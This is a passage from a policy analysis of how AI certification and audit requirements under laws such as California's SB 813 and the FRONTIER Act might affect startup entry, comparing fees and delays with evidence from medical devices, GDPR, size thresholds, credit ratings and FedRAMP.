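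Most startups don't need the $10 million program. A scheduling assistant, for example, doesn't need to be tested for its ability to help design a weapon, so a sensible verifier would sell its developer a smaller review. But the law may not allow this. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, the May 2025 draft of SB 813 let an MRO tailor its plan to one part of the market but required every plan to include an approach to cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, "malign persuasion" and models that escape control. An MRO that certified only scheduling software would have had to explain how it would handle those dangers, and would probably have passed the expense on to its clients.

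The prices at the top of the table mostly cover the work of following rules, which the startup's own staff would do, and only part of them pays for an outside check. They also leave out repeat checks, which a startup that changes its product often might need. At $7,500 for each verification and one new version a month, it would pay $90,000 a year, or 1.8% of its budget, which it could still afford. It could not afford twelve reviews at $100,000 each, which would total $1.2 million, or about 24% of its budget.

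Waiting could again cost more than the review. If the $5 million has to last two years, the startup spends about $208,000 a month, and a three-month wait for a verifier uses up $625,000 before the product earns anything. The European Commission had a similar worry about the AI Act because some member states were late in setting up the authorities that approve assessment bodies. Officials warned that companies might have to delay their products or pay more to use a body in another country.

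### Who has entered the market since 2023

Few companies train the largest models. In early 2025, fewer than ten developers appeared to have trained one with more than 1.5 × 10^25 operations, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an Epoch AI count from about the same time of 30 models above 10^25 operations, which suggests that a few developers had trained most of them. CSIS's comparison of May 2026 included only about 18 models above that threshold, so such counts depend heavily on which models the researchers include. The counts also don't measure how evenly sales are divided among developers.

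Yet some of the best-known competitors, including xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, started as recently as 2023. By May 2026, xAI was one of only two companies known to have passed 10^26 operations, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models two months later. High costs have not kept every new company from reaching the frontier. But all three companies started before any American state had regulated frontier developers, so their success does not show how a newcomer would fare under an audit law.

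The training run for DeepSeek's V3, the model that the company then developed into R1, reportedly cost about $6 million. A $10 million oversight program would have cost more than that run, although the $6 million leaves out earlier experiments and the purchase of chips. A fixed audit fee is largest relative to training costs for the most efficient developers. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would exempt a company that spent so little in total, but the company would still pay full price for a certificate that costs every developer the same.

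People who list the obstacles to competing in AI usually start with inputs such as data and computing power. Engine Advocacy pointed to the cost of both, and the signatories of the July 2026 letter on open weights asked the government to help startups with them. In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority raised concerns about large companies' control over chips, data and routes to customers, and about their partnerships with AI developers. Alongside duties for large developers, California's SB 53 called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, to address the lack of computing power. The state estimated that the planning alone would cost $2.5 million (California Assembly Committee on Appropriations).

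The European Commission asked small and medium-sized companies what made the AI Act difficult for them. The most common reply, from 30%, was uncertainty about which rules applied, and 12% mentioned a lack of resources. The question covered only one law, so the replies don't show whether regulation is a bigger obstacle than the price of chips. They do suggest that a startup may gain more from knowing early whether a rule covers it than from a discount on the fee.

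### Frontier models, smaller models, applications and verifiers

For frontier models, defenders of oversight have the stronger argument about cost. An audit program costs 1% to 3% of the spending that brings a company into the large tier. That is minor compared with the cost of chips and researchers, and abolishing the program would not bring in many new competitors. Investors would not have to take the cost seriously until it reached roughly $100 million over three years. Delays and suspensions are a bigger concern than fees.

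Smaller and open-weight models are much more exposed to compliance costs. A university group might train a useful model for $50,000, which is what OpenAI spent training GPT-2. A review at the Commission's lowest price would add about a third to that cost, and a $400,000 review would cost eight times as much as the training. For a model that cost $2.1 million to train, like GPT-3, a $400,000 review would add 19%. Many small groups would go without a certificate unless someone else paid for the review.

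In the market for applications, the critics are right if a certificate costs several hundred thousand dollars, but mostly wrong if it costs a few tens of thousands. At around $100,000, or 2% of the startup's budget, the fee starts to use money the startup would otherwise spend on hiring. The official estimates are lower than that, but they are for rules that mostly let companies assess themselves, while a certificate requires an outside verifier.

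Verifiers also face entry costs, mainly for staff. They need the same specialists that frontier labs hire, and the labs can pay more. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that California will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators and money for new organizations that want to become evaluators. A pool that paid for reviews would help verifiers, and it would also help startups if small developers could contribute less than large ones.

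### Data that would settle the question

Published audit fees would do more to resolve the dispute than another forecast. California's Government Operations Agency could require IVO applicants to disclose their prices by client size and type of review. Connecticut's pilot is small enough for the state to publish every fee and how many days each review took. The federal FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the market for IVOs, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The summary lists the state of the market and the verifiers' independence as topics but not their prices. Congress could easily add prices to the reporting requirement.

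The share of small developers that get certified would also help, but only alongside their reasons for applying or not. A low share could mean that certification is too expensive or that its protection is not worth having, and a high share could mean that certification is good value or that customers insist on it. Officials would need to ask companies why they did not apply, and count those that started a review and gave up.

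An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. A state could pay the fee for a randomly chosen half of the small developers that asked for help, then compare the two groups two years later. If the developers that got help had more customers or raised money more easily, the fee was keeping the others from something valuable. If both groups did equally well, either the certificate was worth little or other costs were holding them back. Fifty reviews at $100,000 each would cost $5 million.

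## What happened to entry in other industries

No state has run an experiment on how oversight affects entry by AI developers. But rule changes in other industries come close to one, and economists have used them to test whether fewer companies enter when oversight gets heavier and more enter when it gets lighter. The American medical device market is the closest match to an exchange of oversight for legal protection, because a manufacturer whose device passes the strictest federal review is also shielded from many lawsuits.

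### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices generally need premarket approval based on clinical evidence. For most Class II devices, the maker only has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers of Class I devices usually only have to register their facilities. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies that put the average cost of satisfying the FDA at $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device. In return, Class III approval blocks many claims under state law, as the Supreme Court held in 2008. Many Class II devices also had substantial protection in the 1990s, but Class I devices have none.

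Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved established types of device to a less strictly regulated class. Twelve types went from Class III to Class II, which cut their makers' costs and left the legal protection largely in place. A larger group went from Class II to Class I, and its makers no longer faced review but lost the protection. Rogers compared these devices with others that had similar records of patents and submissions, with devices for similar ailments, and with devices that the FDA reclassified later. The groups had followed similar trends before the moves.

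After the moves from Class III to Class II, the number of companies submitting their first device to the FDA rose by 600% from a low base, from about one per device type per decade to about seven. In patent records, where newcomers are more common, the increase was between 164% and 284%, depending on the comparison group. Companies with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. Rogers also checked whether the newcomers were subsidiaries of large companies, and found that only one of 20 new makers of spinal implants was.

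The moves from Class II to Class I are better evidence about bargains, because companies escaped the review and lost the legal protection at the same time. The number of new companies filing patents rose by 72%, when it should have fallen if newcomers had valued the protection more than they disliked the review. This is probably the best evidence for the economists' argument, since it suggests that review and legal protection together had kept newcomers out. The increase was smaller than after moves from Class III to Class II, but that doesn't show that losing the protection deterred anyone, because companies also saved less. By the survey's averages, a company saved $24 million when its device moved to Class I, compared with $51 million when one moved to Class II.

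Rogers had to count patents in the second case because makers of Class I devices mostly submit nothing to the FDA, but a company that files a patent may never sell a product. The review was also compulsory, and every maker of a device type lost its protection at the same time. If the bargain were optional, an uncertified startup would compete with incumbents that still had their protection. That could be worse for the startup than either situation Rogers compared.

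More surprisingly, Rogers also found that after devices moved to Class I, hospitalizations linked to them fell by 61% to 71%, and inventors paid more attention to safety in their patents. He thinks the main reason is that companies could now lose in court. Small companies improved less than large ones and more often ended lawsuits in bankruptcy, which is consistent with Shavell's analysis of defendants who cannot pay. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices, whose makers had no legal protection to lose, and the safety of those devices did not change. So legal protection may have made manufacturers less careful.

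This is not a reason to stop reviewing new AI models. The FDA chose devices with relatively good safety records, and Rogers estimates that lighter review increases the share of serious accidents until a device type is about 30 years old, for moves out of Class III, or 63 years old, for moves out of Class II. Even in his main comparison, moves out of Class III seem to have led to more hospitalizations. Engineers are still discovering how AI agents fail, whereas they already know how a device such as a ventilator tube fails.

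Waiting for approval can deter newcomers as much as paying for it. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the companies that followed it. She estimates that this delay costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. The share of companies short of money was 25% to 52% lower among the pioneers than among the followers, according to the Smith School of Business. Small companies may have other reasons to let someone else go first, but the delays had little to do with how novel the technology was, and they shrank after the FDA published guidelines on what it wanted to see.

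The first labs to use an IVO might likewise bear the burden of teaching the verifier, and a startup that applied later would benefit. But a startup with a new kind of product would bear that burden itself. Clear criteria would help it, especially if they left officials little room to delay. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) finds that more companies entered when politicians could check one another's power over permits. The increase was largest for the smallest companies and shrank steadily with company size.

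Comparing countries can show how lighter review affects a market, although countries also differ in many other ways. Until recently, Europe often approved high-risk devices after bench tests or a small trial, while the FDA wanted a large randomized one. Europeans therefore had less evidence about how well their stents (tubes that hold an artery open) would work, but they had more models. An article from LSE reports that European doctors had 39 to choose from and American doctors had 11. The models that never reached the United States made up 81% of those on the European market but only 23% of the stents European doctors used, so Americans missed less than the number of models suggests.

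Europe has since tightened its rules. It relies on notified bodies, which are mostly private certifiers that manufacturers choose and pay, much like IVOs. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* puts the median time from application to certificate at 19 to 22 months for medical devices. Much of that time goes to steps before and after the technical assessment. The figures come from a voluntary industry survey, so they may be too high. From 2028, each notified body will have to publish its own median time. If AI certification took as long, the application startup in the earlier example would spend most of its $5 million while waiting.

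### Privacy law in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Companies that comply get no protection from lawsuits, so studies of the law show the effect of compliance duties alone.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used in 2018 to sell advertising, count visitors or host content. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, sites were using 15% fewer vendors. They mostly kept the leading ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration in the vendor market was 17% higher. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, so the sites, rather than their visitors, seem to have chosen which vendors to drop.

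A website could be responsible for what its vendors did with personal data, so a well-known vendor may have looked like a smaller legal risk, even though the law didn't require websites to prefer large vendors. A hospital might choose an AI supplier in the same way, especially if certification protected customers too, as in the March 2025 draft of SB 813.

By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3% higher. Websites may have relaxed when no penalties came, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Vendor use had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to separate that growth from the law's effect. They also had no data on prices. Vendors selling privacy compliance clearly gained from the law, because use of them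 more than doubled. AI verifiers could expect similar gains from a certification law.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, report a much larger effect. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%. The number of apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much, so the missing apps would have included many successes. The lost stents, by contrast, were mostly products that few doctors used. When developers cannot predict which products will succeed, a rule that discourages unpromising products also prevents some that would have succeeded. AI applications are probably more like phone apps than stents in this respect.

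A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes much of the decline to Google. The company had started to remove outdated and poor-quality apps from its store, and more than 116,000 disappeared in one day, over a month before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the total number of apps in its store fell by only about a tenth in the quarters after the law took effect.

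The critique seriously weakens the claim about apps that disappeared. It weakens the claim about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues show that new releases in Apple's store also fell by about half, which Google's purge can't explain. But the fall began in 2017, before the law applied. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, though a decline that began for some other reason would look the same. They also had few unaffected apps for comparison, because the law covers any company with users in Europe.

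Their survey of 650 German app developers suggests a smaller effect. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These numbers may be too low, since the survey did not include developers who had left the industry.

Estimates of GDPR's cost depend heavily on what researchers measure. Research described by MIT Sloan found that it raised the average cost of data by 20%. But data is a small part of most companies' expenses, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the total cost of production rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. It describes the heavier burden on small firms as a more reliable finding than any of the averages, and recommends keeping the heaviest duties for the largest companies. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a review of dozens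 of papers on privacy rules that also found that small businesses bear most of the burden.

Surveys cited in ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* put the typical cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized companies and $70 million for large ones. The cost rises with company size, and large companies pay about 41 times as much. But if they have 400 times the sales, as in the earlier illustrative table, the smaller companies still pay nearly ten times as much per dollar of revenue.

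At least one market moved in the other direction. Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found that GDPR reduced concentration among social media companies in the European Union between 2015 and 2020 and affected large companies more. The effect was very weak after 2020. The markets may have differed because social networks collect personal data for themselves and were direct targets of the law, while web vendors depended on the opinions of nervous customers. If so, an AI law aimed at the largest labs could burden those labs most and still lead their business customers to avoid smaller suppliers.

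### Companies that stay below a threshold

Exempting small companies should prevent much of this harm, but some companies then avoid growing. In France, many labor laws apply to companies with 50 or more employees, and an unusual number of companies have exactly 49. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French companies from 1995 to 2007 to estimate how large they would have been without the rules. It finds that the rules cost companies the same as a 2.3% tax on labor. Small companies gained the most, as defenders of AI thresholds would hope, while workers lost the most. The total loss was 3.4% of national income, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

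*Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* estimates a far lower cost for the same French threshold: about one year of an average employee's salary when a company first reaches 50 employees, then a payroll tax of 0.04%. For a company with 50 workers, that tax equals about a week of one worker's pay each year, while the 2.3% tax would equal more than one full salary. The estimates differ so much because they use different models of how companies decide to grow. A cluster of companies just below a threshold shows that some are avoiding it, but not that crossing it is expensive, because even a mild duty can deter a company from hiring a fiftieth worker who would add little profit.

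The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a closer parallel to AI audits. It requires an outside auditor to vouch for a public company's internal controls over its financial reports, and a large AI developer's auditor would do a similar job under the FRONTIER Act. This requirement has applied only to companies whose public float, the market value of the shares that insiders do not hold, is at least $75 million (Dharmapala, 2016, *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)*).

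Iliev's *The effect of SOX section 404* compares companies that had to comply with the act's rules on internal controls with similar ones that did not. American companies with a public float below $75 million could delay complying, and foreign companies below $700 million could delay the auditor's part. Companies that complied reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had wanted. But compliance reduced the market value of small companies, so investors apparently thought it cost them more than it was worth. Share prices leave out any benefit to the public, which could be most of the benefit in the case of AI safety.

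Some companies tried to stay below the public float threshold by investing less, paying more cash to shareholders and announcing more bad news than comparable companies. *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) describes another way to stay below it. Public float counts shares but not debt, so a growing company had a reason to borrow money instead of selling stock.

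AI developers could also adjust the revenue or compute that the law measures. This would be harder to detect than in France, because only a few AI developers are close to any threshold. The effect on competition could still be large if one of them is the company most likely to challenge the leaders.

### When recognition became a license

Official recognition can become compulsory in practice, as it did for credit rating agencies. Anyone may publish an opinion on whether a borrower will repay its bonds. But in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made the amount of capital that stockbrokers must hold depend on the ratings of their bonds, and counted only ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies. It immediately recognized Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Other regulators then adopted the same category for banks, insurers and pension funds, so many of the largest investors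 could not use a new agency's ratings to satisfy their regulators.

Over the next 25 years, the SEC recognized only four more agencies, and mergers had reduced the total to the original three by the end of 2000, as the economist Lawrence White recounts in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010). The SEC had never published clear criteria for recognition. A newcomer had to be widely used before the SEC would recognize it, but few investors would use an agency without that recognition.

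Recognition also brought legal protection. From 1982 to 2010, recognized agencies were exempt from liability as experts under securities law when a company quoted their ratings in documents for selling bonds. Unrecognized agencies were not exempt, so established agencies had a protection that newcomers lacked, which was not the case in Rogers's study. When Congress repealed the exemption in 2010, the agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, and part of the bond market stalled until the SEC agreed not to enforce a rule that required the quotations. This suggests the protection was valuable, but its effect on entry is hard to separate from that of the captive demand for recognized ratings.

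Congress had already made entry easier in 2006 by creating a registration process with deadlines for credit rating agencies. Several new agencies registered, but the original three have kept well over 90% of outstanding ratings. Recognition probably helped to preserve this concentration but did not create it, since the three had dominated the business before 1975. Once investors were used to three names, easier registration did little to change their habits.

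A more recent example is cloud computing, where companies have generally needed authorization under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) since 2011 to sell services to federal agencies. The vendor usually pays an accredited private assessor to test its product. In January 2024, the Government Accountability Office found that reported authorization costs ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because vendors and agencies had counted different expenses. Many vendors also had to find an agency willing to sponsor them, which is hard for a startup with no government customers. In 2025, the program began testing a faster route that needs no sponsor and relies more on automated checks.

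A vendor can sell to private customers without FedRAMP, but other public buyers have adopted similar requirements. Texas, for example, created its own certification for cloud services that state agencies buy. It accepts FedRAMP authorization as a substitute, so an authorized vendor does not have to pay for the same tests twice. AI certificates still lack this kind of recognition across governments.

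Some small vendors avoid most of the cost by running their software inside a larger company's authorized system. Palantir, a large government contractor, sells this as a service. This lets a startup enter the market sooner, but makes it depend on a company that may also be its competitor. An AI startup that relied on a large lab's certificate would be in the same position.

### Studies that found no general effect

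Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok found in *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (2018) that the growth in federal regulation could not explain the decades-long fall in the rate at which Americans start companies. They tested whether the most heavily regulated industries had lost the most startups, as would be expected if compliance costs usually kept newcomers out. They measured regulation by how often words such as "shall" and "must" appear in the rules for each industry, and combined this measure with federal data on new companies.

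The absence of an effect across the economy counts against the idea that all regulation deters entry. It is much weaker evidence about any particular rule, because a count of words treats a ban on one ingredient much like a requirement to run a clinical trial. Rules that help newcomers, such as those that force incumbents to share a network, also contain the word "must", so they add to the count. The result is therefore compatible with the large effects in medical devices.

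Mid-sized companies can spend a larger share of their wage bill on compliance than small ones. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), by Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, used data on the jobs people do to estimate how much of each employer's wage bill pays for compliance work. The average was 1.34% between 2002 and 2014. The share rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell. Exemptions could explain the low share at small workplaces, and economies of scale could explain the lower share at very large ones.

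This method leaves out fees to outside lawyers and auditors, which small companies are more likely to need. It also covers only existing companies, so it misses founders who gave up. Still, the result suggests that where exemptions are common, the heaviest burden may fall on mid-sized companies that have lost their exemptions but are still too small to spread the cost. The coding company in the earlier example is roughly in that position.

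### What transfers to AI

Few of these industries combined compulsory inspection, legal protection and high costs in the way that an AI bargain might.

| Case | Was the oversight compulsory? | Did it bring legal protection? | AI market it tells us most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Yes | Yes, in the stricter classes | Applications with expensive certificates |
| GDPR and web vendors | Yes | No | Applications and smaller models sold to businesses |
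| GDPR and phone apps | Yes | No | Consumer applications |
| French labor law and Sarbanes-Oxley | Above a certain size | No | Model developers close to a threshold |
| Credit ratings | Not formally | Yes, from 1982 to 2010 | Verifiers |
| FedRAMP | Only for sales to government | No | Applications sold to public agencies |

The medical device results would be misleading if applied to frontier models. In the survey of device makers that Rogers cites, the full cost of bringing a product to market was about $31 million in Class II and $94 million in Class III, and FDA-related work made up more than three-quarters of it. Removing an expense of that size could easily multiply the number of newcomers, but oversight would be only a small part of a frontier developer's budget. Stern's findings on delay are more relevant to frontier models.

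For applications, the comparison depends on the price of a certificate. If one cost several hundred thousand dollars and took more than a year to get, the increases in entry that Rogers found would be a reasonable guide to how many startups the requirement might keep out.

The evidence from web vendors applies even if certificates are cheap, because it is about how customers act when they worry about their own liability. It is most relevant to startups and developers of smaller models that sell to hospitals, banks and schools. The effect on vendors lasted only months in most categories, but enforcement was weak. A customer that could lose a lawsuit over an uncertified AI product would have a more lasting reason to stay with a large supplier.

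None of these studies covers anything closely comparable to open-weight models. Most of the companies studied sold a product or service and could raise prices to pay for compliance, which a university group that publishes its weights for free cannot do. The closest evidence may be the phone apps that small developers withdrew because the apps earned too little to justify the work.

The history of credit ratings is most relevant to competition among verifiers. Connecticut will choose its few independent verification organizations (IVOs) before anyone knows which methods work best. If insurers and hospitals then accept only those IVOs, a later verifier with a cheaper method might struggle to find customers, even if the state removed its limit on their number. Publishing the selection criteria and setting a deadline for each decision would take little effort at the start, but rating agencies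 seeking SEC recognition waited 31 years for both.
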